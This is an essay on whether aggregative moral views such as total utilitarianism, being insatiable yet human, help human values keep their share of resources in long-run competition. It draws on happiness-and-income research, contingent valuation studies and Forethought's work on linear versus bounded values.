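# Total utilitarianism and other aggregative ethics as insatiable human values in long-run competition

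## Satiable, insatiable and linear values

Total utilitarianism is the moral view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. It is a form of aggregative ethics, a family of views on which the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, such as lives or experiences. Philosophers mostly discuss these views as guides to action, but they also bear on whether human values will fade if agents compete for resources over a very long time, because humans want only a limited amount.

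The argument for a "yes" starts with people who want a good life for themselves and their families, and who stop accumulating once they have the modest wealth it requires. Other agents, such as firms, states, machines or unusually driven people, never stop reinvesting their gains. If the two groups start with equal holdings, and the first spends all its returns while the second grows its holdings by 2 per cent a year through reinvestment, then even without theft or conquest the second group holds 88 per cent of the total after a century and more than 99.99 per cent after five centuries.

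Total utilitarians complicate this forecast because their values are both human and insatiable. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed utilitarianism in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and many people hold some version of it today. A total utilitarian never has enough, and values a second galaxy of happy people as much as the first. How much this helps human values in a long competition depends on exactly what "enough" means.

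### Three shapes of value

A value is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost fully, so that more resources add almost nothing. It is insatiable if more resources always add something worth having, whether at a constant or a falling rate. The strongest common form of insatiable value is linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources, well used, produce twice the value.

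Let R be the amount of resources an agent controls, in any unit (a year's income, a star system). Three formulas for how much value the agent gets from R show the difference.

| Resources (R) | Satiable: R/(1+R) | Logarithmic: log₁₀(1+R) | Linear: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 2 | 99 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 3 | 999 |

Each formula has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column. Going from 9 to 99 units raises the satiable value from 0.90 to 0.99, and any further resources, even the rest of the universe, can add at most another 0.01. Linear value rises elevenfold over the same step. Logarithmic value doubles, then gains one more point with every further tenfold increase. It is insatiable because it grows without limit, but it is not linear because each additional unit adds less than the one before.

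*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-best future would be to reach, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025, explains such numbers in terms of gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. The same test applies to the formulas in the table. An agent that holds 9 units might be offered a bet that would leave it with either 99 units or none. Under the satiable formula, it should refuse unless its chance of winning is above about 91 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent under the logarithmic formula and about 9 per cent under the linear one. The shape of a value therefore governs how much its holder will risk or give up to get more.

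Forethought similarly divides moral views into bounded ones, which put a ceiling on value however large or good the world is, and unbounded ones, which don't. On an unbounded view, the most value one can get from a stock of resources may grow in proportion to the stock (linearly), more slowly, or faster. Forethought finds faster-than-linear views very implausible, partly because someone who held one would accept a high probability of human extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. That leaves linear views as the most demanding that anyone is likely to hold.

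The word "satiable" has an older use in moral philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, called a principle satiable if it can be completely met and insatiable if it can always be satisfied to a higher degree. His example of a satiable principle was making people happy, and he criticised utilitarians for interpreting it as maximising pleasure, his example of an insatiable one. He thought the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are all satiable.

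Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, doubts that Raz can. His doubt rests on a later case of Raz's, in which a lifeguard can reach either three drowning people or two others, but not all five. Raz argued that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should save the three because that comes closer to full compliance. Edward thinks a theory that admits demands nobody can meet has no good way to exclude insatiable ones.

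The objection may hold against Raz, but the two kinds of demand differ in how they respond to resources. With a faster boat, the lifeguard can save all five people and fully meet that demand, whereas no number of galaxies would fully meet the demand to maximise pleasure. Raz's definition of satiable is also stricter than the one used here. The formula R/(1+R) never quite reaches 1, so it would count as insatiable by his test. The looser test is more useful for competition over resources, because hardly anyone will struggle for a billion extra galaxies to get a billionth closer to contentment.

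The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He expected that within about a century people would satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would prefer to put their energies into non-economic purposes. He allowed that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But this is an unusual kind of insatiability, because superiority depends on the gap between people, and doubling everyone's resources does nothing to satisfy the wish for it.

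### Why total utilitarianism looks linear

According to total utilitarianism, we can improve the world by making existing lives better or by adding more lives worth living. On this view, a hundred people at a wellbeing of 10 are as good as two hundred at 5. The view looks linear because adding lives counts as an improvement.

If each person's wellbeing follows the satiable formula above, a hundred units of resources spent on one person produce 0.99 units of wellbeing, and another hundred add almost nothing. The first hundred spread evenly over a hundred people produce 0.5 each, or 50 in total, and two hundred units spread over two hundred people produce 100. Total wellbeing can thus grow in proportion to resources even though each person is easily satisfied. Somebody who wants little for herself can therefore hold a moral view on which more resources are always better, without any change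 in human nature.

The affectable universe, meaning the galaxies that something sent from Earth could still reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Forethought calculates that, on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise go to extremely good uses. Forethought treats total utilitarianism as the model case of a linear view but calls it only approximately linear, since a civilisation may get rising or falling returns from extra resources at some scales. The approximation should be good over very large regions, because the universe is much the same everywhere at that scale. The derivation in a later section covers whether linearity holds up under closer examination and which other moral views share it.

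### Resources as means and as ends

A total utilitarian wants galaxies for the lives they can support. Other agents may have growth-only values, meaning that they want expansion or power only for its own sake. Some authors call these agents "locusts". Both kinds of agent are insatiable, and they may behave the same way for a very long time while there is still unclaimed territory. Their behavior differs when it is time to use the resources they have gathered. The utilitarian has to stop gathering at some point and turn resources into wellbeing, because otherwise the whole effort was worthless by utilitarian standards.

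Keynes made the same distinction about money. He separated the love of money as a means to the enjoyments of life from the love of money as a possession, which he called "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He also borrowed a story from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*, in which a tailor comes to collect a bill that has been doubling for years and is now two thousand pounds. The Professor who owes it asks if he would rather wait another year and get four thousand. The tailor agrees, as he evidently does every year, and the Professor explains that he will never have to pay. The tailor wants the money as a means, but because he always waits, he never spends any of it, just like a pure hoarder. An insatiable agent that values resources for what they can buy therefore needs a rule for when to stop saving.

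It is hard to tell from present behaviour which kind of value a person has. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay, points out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for a wide variety of goals, so people who all want them may want them for different ends. Also, when R is small, R/(1+R) is nearly equal to R (at R = 0.01, it is 0.0099), so someone with satiable values and few resources will work and save much as someone with linear values would. The difference shows only among agents who are already rich relative to their own wants, and nobody has yet been rich on a cosmic scale.

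Keynes's view leaves room for one kind of insatiable human aim that has nothing to do with status or hoarding. He thought it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. He had in mind neighbours who were still poor, and helping them is a task that can be finished. The task becomes endless for a total utilitarian, who also counts possible people among the others.

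### Labour, directing values and things valued

Whether humans can compete is a different question from whether human values can compete. To separate the two, it helps to distinguish labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a woman pays a builder to mend her mother's roof, the labour is the builder's, the value that directs it is the woman's concern for her mother, and the thing valued is the mother's comfort. The distinction seldom comes up because in much of working life one person works at her own direction for her own benefit.

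Suppose machines come to do almost every job better and more cheaply than people can. Human labour would then be uncompetitive, and people could not safely rely on it for influence, but human values could still compete. If the machines work toward ends that people have set, people can still direct as much labour as they can pay for, and their machines can bargain, build and defend territory as well as any rival's. This requires people to give machines their ends accurately and to keep control of what the machines earn. An owner who fails at either loses influence, whether her values are satiable or insatiable.

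The things valued need not be human either. A total utilitarian may care about animals or digital minds as much as about people, so in a future that went well by her standards, both the workers and most of the beneficiaries might be non-human. The values directing that future would still have come from a human being, and this is what "human values" means in the question of long-run competition.

### How a value gains or loses share

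A value's share is the fraction of all resources controlled by agents who hold it. This share can change in three ways: the holders may grow faster or slower than others, save more or less of what they earn, or trade.

Growth is how quickly an agent can turn resources into more resources, by investing better or reaching empty territory sooner. Saving is separate, since two agents with identical returns will end up with different amounts of wealth if one of them consumes more. Keynes traced Britain's foreign investments to the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580, of which Queen Elizabeth put about £40,000 into the Levant Company. By 1930 British foreign investments were worth around £4 billion and earned about 6½ per cent a year. The country spent half of that income and reinvested the other half, and on Keynes's reckoning every pound of 1580 had become £100,000. A rival who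 earned the same return over those 350 years and reinvested all of it would have finished with roughly 50,000 times as much. That is far more than the world contained, so returns would have collapsed long before. Compounding always runs into this limit, but a steady difference in saving can decide who holds most of the resources by the time it does.

Trade can shift agents' shares of resources even when they grow and save at the same rate. If an agent with the satiable formula has 999 units, giving up 900 of them lowers its value from 0.999 to 0.99, a drop of less than 1 per cent, while an agent with linear values would give a lot in exchange for 900 units. Some of these bargains are moral trades, in which each party takes part because the exchange improves the world by that party's own moral view.

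Different judgements about growth, saving and trade lead to four views of the long run. The first is that human values are mostly satiable, so their share of resources will shrink as contented people stop accumulating, or perhaps hand the accumulating over to agents who seek growth. The second is that people with aggregative values can compete as well as anyone, because they can copy any rival's strategy for gaining resources and put off spending until the competition is over. The third, more pessimistic, is that growth-only values win, because an agent who wants resources only for growth can burn them for speed in ways that anyone with another use for them would regret. The fourth is that abundance and trade favour linear values, because people with satiable wants will trade away distant galaxies for little in return, and people who always have a use for one more will end up with most of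 them.

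## The view that human values are mostly satiable

Much evidence suggests that most people would be content with limited resources, both for themselves and for the world. The inference that this contentment leads to a shrinking share of resources gets less scrutiny and is weaker than it seems.

### Income and happiness

Researchers have long disagreed about whether happiness stops rising with income above some level. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton estimated that level at about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked US residents whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose by about the same amount with each doubling of household income, then levelled off.

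*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth 2021) found no such point. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed US adults on their smartphones, usually three times a day for several weeks, and collected about 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

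Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and traced the plateau to an unhappy minority (*Income and emotional well-being*, 2023). Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising. In the middle of the happiness distribution it kept rising at a steady rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They think the older survey missed this because its yes-or-no questions could detect misery but not degrees of happiness. People on high incomes already scored 89 per cent of its maximum for positive feelings.

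Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the collaborators had taken the $100,000 threshold from the older study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bend fitted hardly better than a straight line, and any levelling off came only above $200,000, where there were few respondents. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also titled *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated a threshold and found evidence for a plateau at around $200,000. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, an analysis of five surveys from the French statistics office INSEE, estimates that life satisfaction stops rising at much lower incomes, €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the UK, with only partial satiation in Australia and the United States.

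Killingsworth has since compared ordinary US workers with millionaires from around the world and with people on the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their lives just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6.

None of these comparisons proves that money causes the difference. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, raise this objection to the joint paper, which compares people at different incomes rather than following the same people as they get richer. Affluence may also have drawbacks. Akkiraju and Rao (2025), in *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, analysed responses from 2.05 million US adults and found that stress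 becomes less common as household income rises to about $63,000, and more common above that.

For long-run competition, how steeply happiness rises with income matters more than where it levels off, if it does. If Killingsworth is right, private happiness is strictly insatiable but grows very slowly with income. In his data, the median person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier on a 100-point scale than the median person at $15,000, so happiness rose by a little over one point with each doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income has less than a third of the effect of a headache. If Killingsworth's curve continued up to cosmic wealth, the owner of a galaxy could give away nine-tenths of it and lose only about four points of happiness. The curve could not continue that far because the scale ends at 100, and the data cannot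 show whether feelings have a ceiling too.

### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, studied this more directly by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". They explained in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) that they offered a choice of prizes in an imaginary lottery because they worried that people would otherwise think about the long hours or crimes it might take to get rich. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before.

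In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries most people chose $1 million or less. But a minority, between 8 and 39 per cent depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence.

People set limits even on goods that have no price. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked two samples, of 2,392 and 6,239 people, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that people typically wanted 70 to 80 per cent of the available health, happiness and freedom, and that the median ideal IQ was about 130. People's ideals for themselves were more moderate in cultures that emphasise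 contradiction and change, but the researchers found no such cultural differences in ideals for society, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*.

However, people's answers about their own lives are a poor guide to their moral values. A total utilitarian could say that her own ideal life would cost $1 million. Another might ask for $100 billion to give away, and Bain and Bongiorno would count her among people with unlimited wants. Others in that group may have what Keynes called relative needs and want to be richer than their neighbours, which would fit their taste for power.

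### Common-sense utopia

Many people's hopes for the world also seem to have a limit. Forethought describes a future called "common-sense utopia", in which the whole society fits inside the solar system. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial beings hardly suffer.

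It is natural to feel that this future leaves little more to hope for. Its inhabitants have what they want, and settling another galaxy would not improve any of their lives. The people who might have lived in other galaxies do not exist, so they cannot miss anything. This future would also be a good continuation of what people alive today care about, including their own lives and their children's. Forethought calls the outlook behind this reaction "easygoing liberalism". On this outlook, what matters is that people can live the lives they want, and material abundance and freedom are basically enough for that.

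On a linear view, by contrast, common-sense utopia would have less than one part in 10²² of the value of an ideal society around all of the affectable universe's stars, which number about 10²². A one-in-10²² chance of that larger society, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be better than common-sense utopia for certain. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-wrote the Forethought essay, considers this the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He also balks at a less extreme gamble, with a 10 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, although on a linear view it is worth twice as much as the sure thing.

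MacAskill has remarked that people who believe in a ceiling on value do so because of intuitions like these, and that a ceiling drawn from intuition would be very low on a cosmic scale. A common-sense utopia around a single star would already be more than halfway to it. The same intuitions would not support a ceiling as high as a million galaxies. MacAskill does not conclude that value is bounded, because he finds the alternatives to linearity deeply problematic too, and bounded views have formal difficulties.

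The gamble is also an imperfect test of how much size matters, because losing it would kill everyone now alive. Someone could refuse it for their sake and still think that twenty utopias are twenty times as good as one. A cleaner test would let the present generation live out its life either way and risk only later generations. If people still refused, that would be better evidence that they see a limit to how much value size can add.

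### Paying to save birds

The best-known evidence that moral concern does not grow with scale comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. Such a spill also harms people who care about the wildlife there but will never visit. Economists estimate this loss by asking people what they would pay to protect the wildlife, a method called contingent valuation.

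Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested whether the amount people say they would pay to protect wildlife depends on how much wildlife is at stake. They surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta about migrating birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year in one version of the questionnaire, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reports average answers of $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups. At face value, people would pay only 10 per cent more to save a hundred times as many birds, a pattern economists call scope insensitivity.

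Carson, an economist, thinks these results reflect bad surveys more than people's values. The questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who went by the percentages would have seen little difference. A few very large answers can also distort the averages. Two other researchers with Exxon funding, David Schkade and John Payne, gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, and got averages of $84, $62 and $122. Carson found that without the two largest answers these become $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. He also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit. He blames most of the contrary results on small samples, poor survey design and settings such as malls, where people do not concentrate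 on the questions.

This evidence refutes the claim that people ignore scale, but it is largely compatible with satiable concern. Carson's tests show only whether people will pay more for more, and he doubts that economic theory can determine how much more they should pay. In the trimmed think-aloud data, a hundredfold increase in birds raises the average payment by less than two-thirds. If people's concern grew in proportion to the number of birds, the average would rise about a hundredfold, to about $5,400, at least until they ran short of money. Limited budgets can explain why nobody offers that much, but not why the average is only $88.

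A stronger objection is that these payments may not measure how much people value the birds. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing, which may feel much the same however many birds are saved. In that case, the wish to feel helpful is satiable, and we learn little from the surveys about how good people think the outcomes are. The dollar amounts also depend on how the question is asked. In a parallel experiment on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that 34 per cent of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the questionnaire named that sum, but only 3 per cent offered as much when asked to name their own figure.

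### People with wider concern

Some people do try to use numbers to guide their generosity. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists, who are committed to doing as much good as possible with what they give, to 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public.

Participants filled in several moral questionnaires, including the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures two beliefs that often go together in philosophy. Impartial beneficence is the belief that we should help wherever it does the most good, however distant the people are from us. Instrumental harm is the belief that it is acceptable to harm a few people for the greater good of many. Both groups of altruists scored higher than the public on impartial beneficence, and the effective altruists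 scored highest. The effective altruists also accepted instrumental harm much more readily, scoring 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors.

The organ donors made a large sacrifice for a stranger without accepting the harsher side of utilitarianism, so unusual generosity is not a reliable sign of aggregative ethics. Impartial concern can also be satiable. Someone who cares equally about every living person has nothing left to do once they are all doing well. Law and colleagues measured how widely participants care about others, but did not ask whether participants would want more people to exist, as a total utilitarian would.

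Beliefs were also a weak guide to how people used their resources. Among the effective altruists, stronger belief in impartial beneficence did not predict how much time or money they reported giving, or their choices in a task where one randomly picked decision sent a real dollar to charity. This matters because values affect a competition for resources only to the extent that they change how people spend and save.

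### Do contented people lose their share?

If contented people stop accumulating, a small minority who always want more can end up with most of the wealth. Suppose that people who want as much money as they can get start with 20 per cent of all wealth and grow it by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else's wealth stays constant. They will hold 64 per cent after one century and 93 per cent after two. If they start with 8 per cent, they will hold 82 per cent after two centuries. These figures assume that heirs share their parents' ambitions, which is doubtful for human families. Bain and Bongiorno also found that unlimited wants are more common among younger people, some of whom may want less as they get older.

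Contented people might still keep accumulating wealth. If someone wants to spend only $100,000 a year and her investments earn $10 million, leaving the rest invested means she saves 99 per cent of her income. That is almost as much as a devoted hoarder saves, even though she doesn't want any more than she has. Her share of total wealth falls only if she earns less, gives the surplus away, as some billionaires do, or neglects it. Neglect is likely over a long period, because she has little reason to look for better returns or pay for an expedition to a distant star. But it would reduce her share much more slowly than spending everything.

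People who are easily satisfied may also keep accumulating resources to protect what they have. An agent with the satiable formula R/(1+R) and 99 units of resources gets a value of 0.99. Consuming another 900 units would add only 0.009. But suppose a powerful neighbour might seize everything the agent owns, and spending the 900 units on defence would cut the chance of this from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduction in risk is worth about 0.02, more than twice as much as the extra consumption.

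How much a satiable agent wants will depend on the resources it needs for security. If a defender has to match its strongest rival, satiable agents must keep up with whoever grows fastest, and if they succeed, their share need not fall. If defence takes few resources, or if law reliably protects small owners from large ones, they can stop growing much earlier. Their share will then decline, though they may not mind if what they keep is enough for them. Satiable agents that try to keep up may still fail, because they will turn down risky growth opportunities that a rival with linear values would accept.

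### Would people keep these intuitions?

People's values in a thousand years may differ from the intuitions they report today, and intuitions about very large numbers may be mistaken. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, let alone 10²² stars. The feeling that one utopia is nearly as good as a galaxy full of them could come from the limits of imagination.

Some evidence suggests that people correct themselves when they can see the comparison. Carson reports that when the same person prices several amounts of a good, the prices almost always vary with the amount. Critics reply that these people are only trying to look consistent. But in a survey about Mono Lake in California, people placed a high value on two successive rises in the water level and a much lower value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. They were evidently considering the effects of each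 change rather than simply paying more for more water.

Forethought gives further reasons to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal. A society can be far too small by the standards of a linear view even if everyone in it is content, so the flaw is easy to miss. People also tend to think that the next improvement will give them most of what they need, then adjust to it and see how much further they could go. The same may happen with utopias, with people raising the level at which they expect to be satisfied each time they get close to it.

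These arguments weaken the case for satiable values but do not defeat it. MacAskill finds his gamble on a utopia twenty times the size troubling even though the numbers in it are easy to grasp. Someone can also understand that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000 without caring a hundred times as much, just as a person who has eaten enough can refuse another meal without making an arithmetic mistake. Failing to care in proportion to the number is a mistake only if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and surveys cannot settle that moral question.

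Forethought sees little reason to think that reflection would make people easier to satisfy. Reflection could also change the long run without leading everyone to the same values. If it led even a modest minority to adopt linear values and save accordingly, their share of wealth could grow in the same way as that of people with unlimited private wants.

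## Which moral views are linear in resources

A moral view that adds up the value of lives is linear in resources only if the total grows in proportion to the resources. That depends mostly on whether extra resources can go to extra lives.

### When a sum of lives grows in proportion

Suppose N people share R units of resources equally, and a person with r units has wellbeing f(r). Total wellbeing is then N·f(R/N). Suppose also that f is concave, meaning that each further unit helps a person less than the one before. If the population stays the same size, total wellbeing is also concave in R.

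Now let the resources pay for new people as well. A total utilitarian will choose whatever N makes N·f(R/N) largest. One more person adds her own wellbeing, f(r), to the total. But her r units have to come from everyone else, and each unit they give up costs them f′(r), the slope of f at that point. It is worth adding people until the gain equals the cost, which happens at a share per person r* where

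f(r*) = r*·f′(r*).

R does not appear in this equation, so the best share per person, r*, does not depend on a civilisation's total resources. As a civilisation gets richer, it should create more people and keep each person's share at r*. It will then have R/r* people with wellbeing f(r*) each. Since f(r*)/r* equals f′(r*), their total wellbeing is R·f′(r*), which is linear in R.

For example, if f(r) = √r − 1, a person needs one unit of resources to reach a wellbeing of zero, the point at which life becomes worth living. The slope is 1/(2√r), so the condition becomes √r − 1 = √r/2, which gives r* = 4. Each person then has a wellbeing of 1, and total wellbeing is R/4. The table compares this with a population fixed at 100.

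| Resources (R) | Total wellbeing, 100 people | Total wellbeing, best population size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 532 | 1,000 |
| 40,000 | 1,900 | 10,000 |
| 400,000 | 6,225 | 100,000 |

With 40,000 units, each of the hundred people has 400 units and a wellbeing of 19, for a total of 1,900. A total utilitarian prefers 10,000 people with 4 units each, because the total is then 10,000, even though each person's wellbeing is only 1. The fixed population's total is still insatiable, since a square root grows without limit. But it is far from linear, because increasing resources a hundredfold, from 4,000 to 400,000 units, raises it only about twelvefold.

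The best share per person stays above zero because starting a life takes resources. The satiable formula r/(1+r) leaves out this requirement, so spreading resources more thinly always raises the total. A hundred units produce a total of 50 if a hundred people share them, 91 if a thousand do and 99 if ten thousand do. The total approaches R, here 100, but never reaches it. The value obtainable is still proportional to resources, but the ideal population would be an infinite number of people with almost nothing each. Real minds need a body or a computer to run on, so it is more realistic to assume that starting a life takes some resources.

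The derivation also assumes that new resources are as useful as the old ones. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned this in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online debate. He agreed that doubling a population might double the value of the outcome, but was not sure that doubling the population amounts to doubling the resources. MacAskill replied that twice as many people would need twice as many resources. This is doubtful on Earth, where people farm the best land first, but more plausible on the scale of galaxies.

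### Other views that add up lives

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2022) calls a moral view additive if the amount each life contributes to a world's value doesn't depend on what other lives the world contains. Total utilitarianism is additive, and so are several views that philosophers have proposed as improvements on it. The derivation works for all of them if we replace each life's wellbeing with its contribution, as long as resources can produce at least one kind of life with a positive contribution.

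On critical-level views, a new life contributes its wellbeing minus some level c, so it improves the world only if its wellbeing is above c. If c is 1 in the example above, the best share per person rises from 4 units to 16. With 40,000 units there would be 2,500 people with a wellbeing of 3, each contributing 2, for a total value of 5,000. In general, the total value is R/8 instead of R/4. A critical-level utilitarian would create fewer and richer people, but would still want the next galaxy as much as the last. But if c is so high that no possible life exceeds it, the best option is to create nobody, however many resources there are.

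In *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, Renström and Spataro find a similar contrast in a model of a growing economy. Under classical utilitarianism, the population should grow as fast as possible. With a critical level in a suitable positive range, the best growth rate is between the fastest and the slowest.

Prioritarians give extra weight to the wellbeing of people who are badly off. They value each life as a concave function of its wellbeing, so the value of giving one person more resources diminishes faster than it does under total utilitarianism. Total value can still grow linearly with resources, because extra resources can support new people who each receive the same share as existing people.

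Suffering-focused views are harder to classify, because how much their holders want depends on what rivals would do with the resources. A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering, so nothing she could build would be better than an empty galaxy. She is satisfied with her own territory as soon as nobody in it suffers. But if other settlers would bring suffering to every galaxy they reached, keeping them out of two galaxies would be twice as good as keeping them out of one. She would then value control of territory linearly, even though she has no use for what is in it. Forethought points out that, on some suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as an eternal nature preserve.

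### Views that discount new lives

Person-affecting views deny that adding happy people makes the world better in itself. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, summed up his version in Tremlett's symposium as "Make people happy, not make happy people". On such a view, increasing N does not in itself add value, although it did in the derivation. Value is therefore concave in resources, and if each person is satiable, total value is satiable too.

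Someone with these views could still want a great deal of resources in two ways. First, MacAskill suggested that technology might extend lives indefinitely. If wellbeing is proportional to the number of happy years a person lives, f becomes linear, and a fixed population can use any amount of resources. Second, St Jules also cares how well future people's lives go, provided they will exist anyway, and he thinks there could be astronomically many of them. But the amount he would want for them then depends on how many people others decide to create.

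Mogensen argued against the idea that creating happy people is neutral by comparing the wellbeing of four possible people in four outcomes, A to D. A dash means that the person never exists in that outcome.

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing. C and D contain the same three people and the same total of 9, so a utilitarian about fixed populations should rank them equally too. Mogensen puts D ahead of C, but a tie is enough for the argument. D differs from A only by one extra happy person, so if creating her is neutral, D is no better than A. Then B is no better than A either. This is hard to believe, because A contains a life not worth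 living and B has two good lives in its place. St Jules found the example "pretty compelling" as a case against ranking whole outcomes as better or worse, but he doubted that ethics needs such a ranking. He thinks ethics should start from what is better or worse for someone.

Another group of views discounts lives that are too similar to one another. Digital minds could make this matter in practice, because a civilisation might look for the design that turns resources into wellbeing most efficiently and then make as many copies as physics allows. If the aim is pleasure, some authors call the result hedonium. Total utilitarians should welcome a universe full of these copies, but many people feel that it would be impoverished.

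One response is that two minds with exactly the same experience amount to a single experience, so a copy adds nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea "Unification" and argues against it. MacAskill, in his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, notes that Unification would hardly change what a total utilitarian should do. Changing the shade of a background object would make the copy's experience new and restore its full value. There are so many possible changes like this that value would remain close to linear in resources.

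Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, proposes a gradual discount for near-duplicate lives. The second copy of a wonderful life is worth almost as much as the first, but further near-duplicates add less and less, and their combined value has a limit. On this view, a better world contains many different kinds of good experiences.

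If K kinds of experience share resources equally, and s(r) is the value of one kind with r units, total value is K·s(R/K). This is the formula for a fixed population, with kinds in place of people. If there are 1,000 kinds and each follows the satiable formula, raising resources from 10 units to 20 nearly doubles the value, from 9.9 to 19.6, but raising them from 1,000 to 2,000 increases it only from 500 to 667. Whether a planet, a galaxy or nothing less than the affectable universe would satisfy someone with this view therefore depends on how many kinds there are, and nobody knows how to count them.

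The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a world of identical best lives to a varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, but says the same is true of giving intrinsic value to art or the natural environment. He adds that most of us would not want to spend our lives repeating our best moment, even if we never got bored.

### Average utilitarianism

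Average utilitarians rank worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so their view is not additive. If nobody else existed, they would do best to create one person and give her all the resources, R. Average wellbeing would then equal her wellbeing, f(R), which is as satiable as she is. MacAskill's counterexample is "Mr Utility Monster", a being who may not be possible, whose wellbeing rises in proportion to the resources he receives. If everyone else's wellbeing stays the same, giving him twice as many resources adds twice as much to the average, which makes the view linear.

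Tarsney and Thomas argue that average utilitarianism can be approximately linear even without a utility monster, because the average includes everyone our choices cannot affect, such as past generations, wild animals and any distant aliens. If this background population has Z members with average wellbeing z, adding N people with wellbeing w changes the overall average by N(w − z)/(N + Z). When Z is much larger than N, the denominator hardly changes as N grows, so the gain is nearly proportional to N(w − z). This is the formula of a critical-level view, with the background average as the critical level.

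In one of their examples, ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise all of them to 2, or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarians should prefer to help the existing people, however many new ones they could create. But suppose there are also ten trillion animals with a wellbeing of zero. Helping the existing people would bring average wellbeing to about 0.002, while creating a hundred billion new people would bring it to about 0.016.

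The real background population is probably large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. If they count a mouse for less than a person, by weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and treat every mammal as a mouse, the total falls to about 2.3 × 10¹³, which is still thousands of times the present human population.

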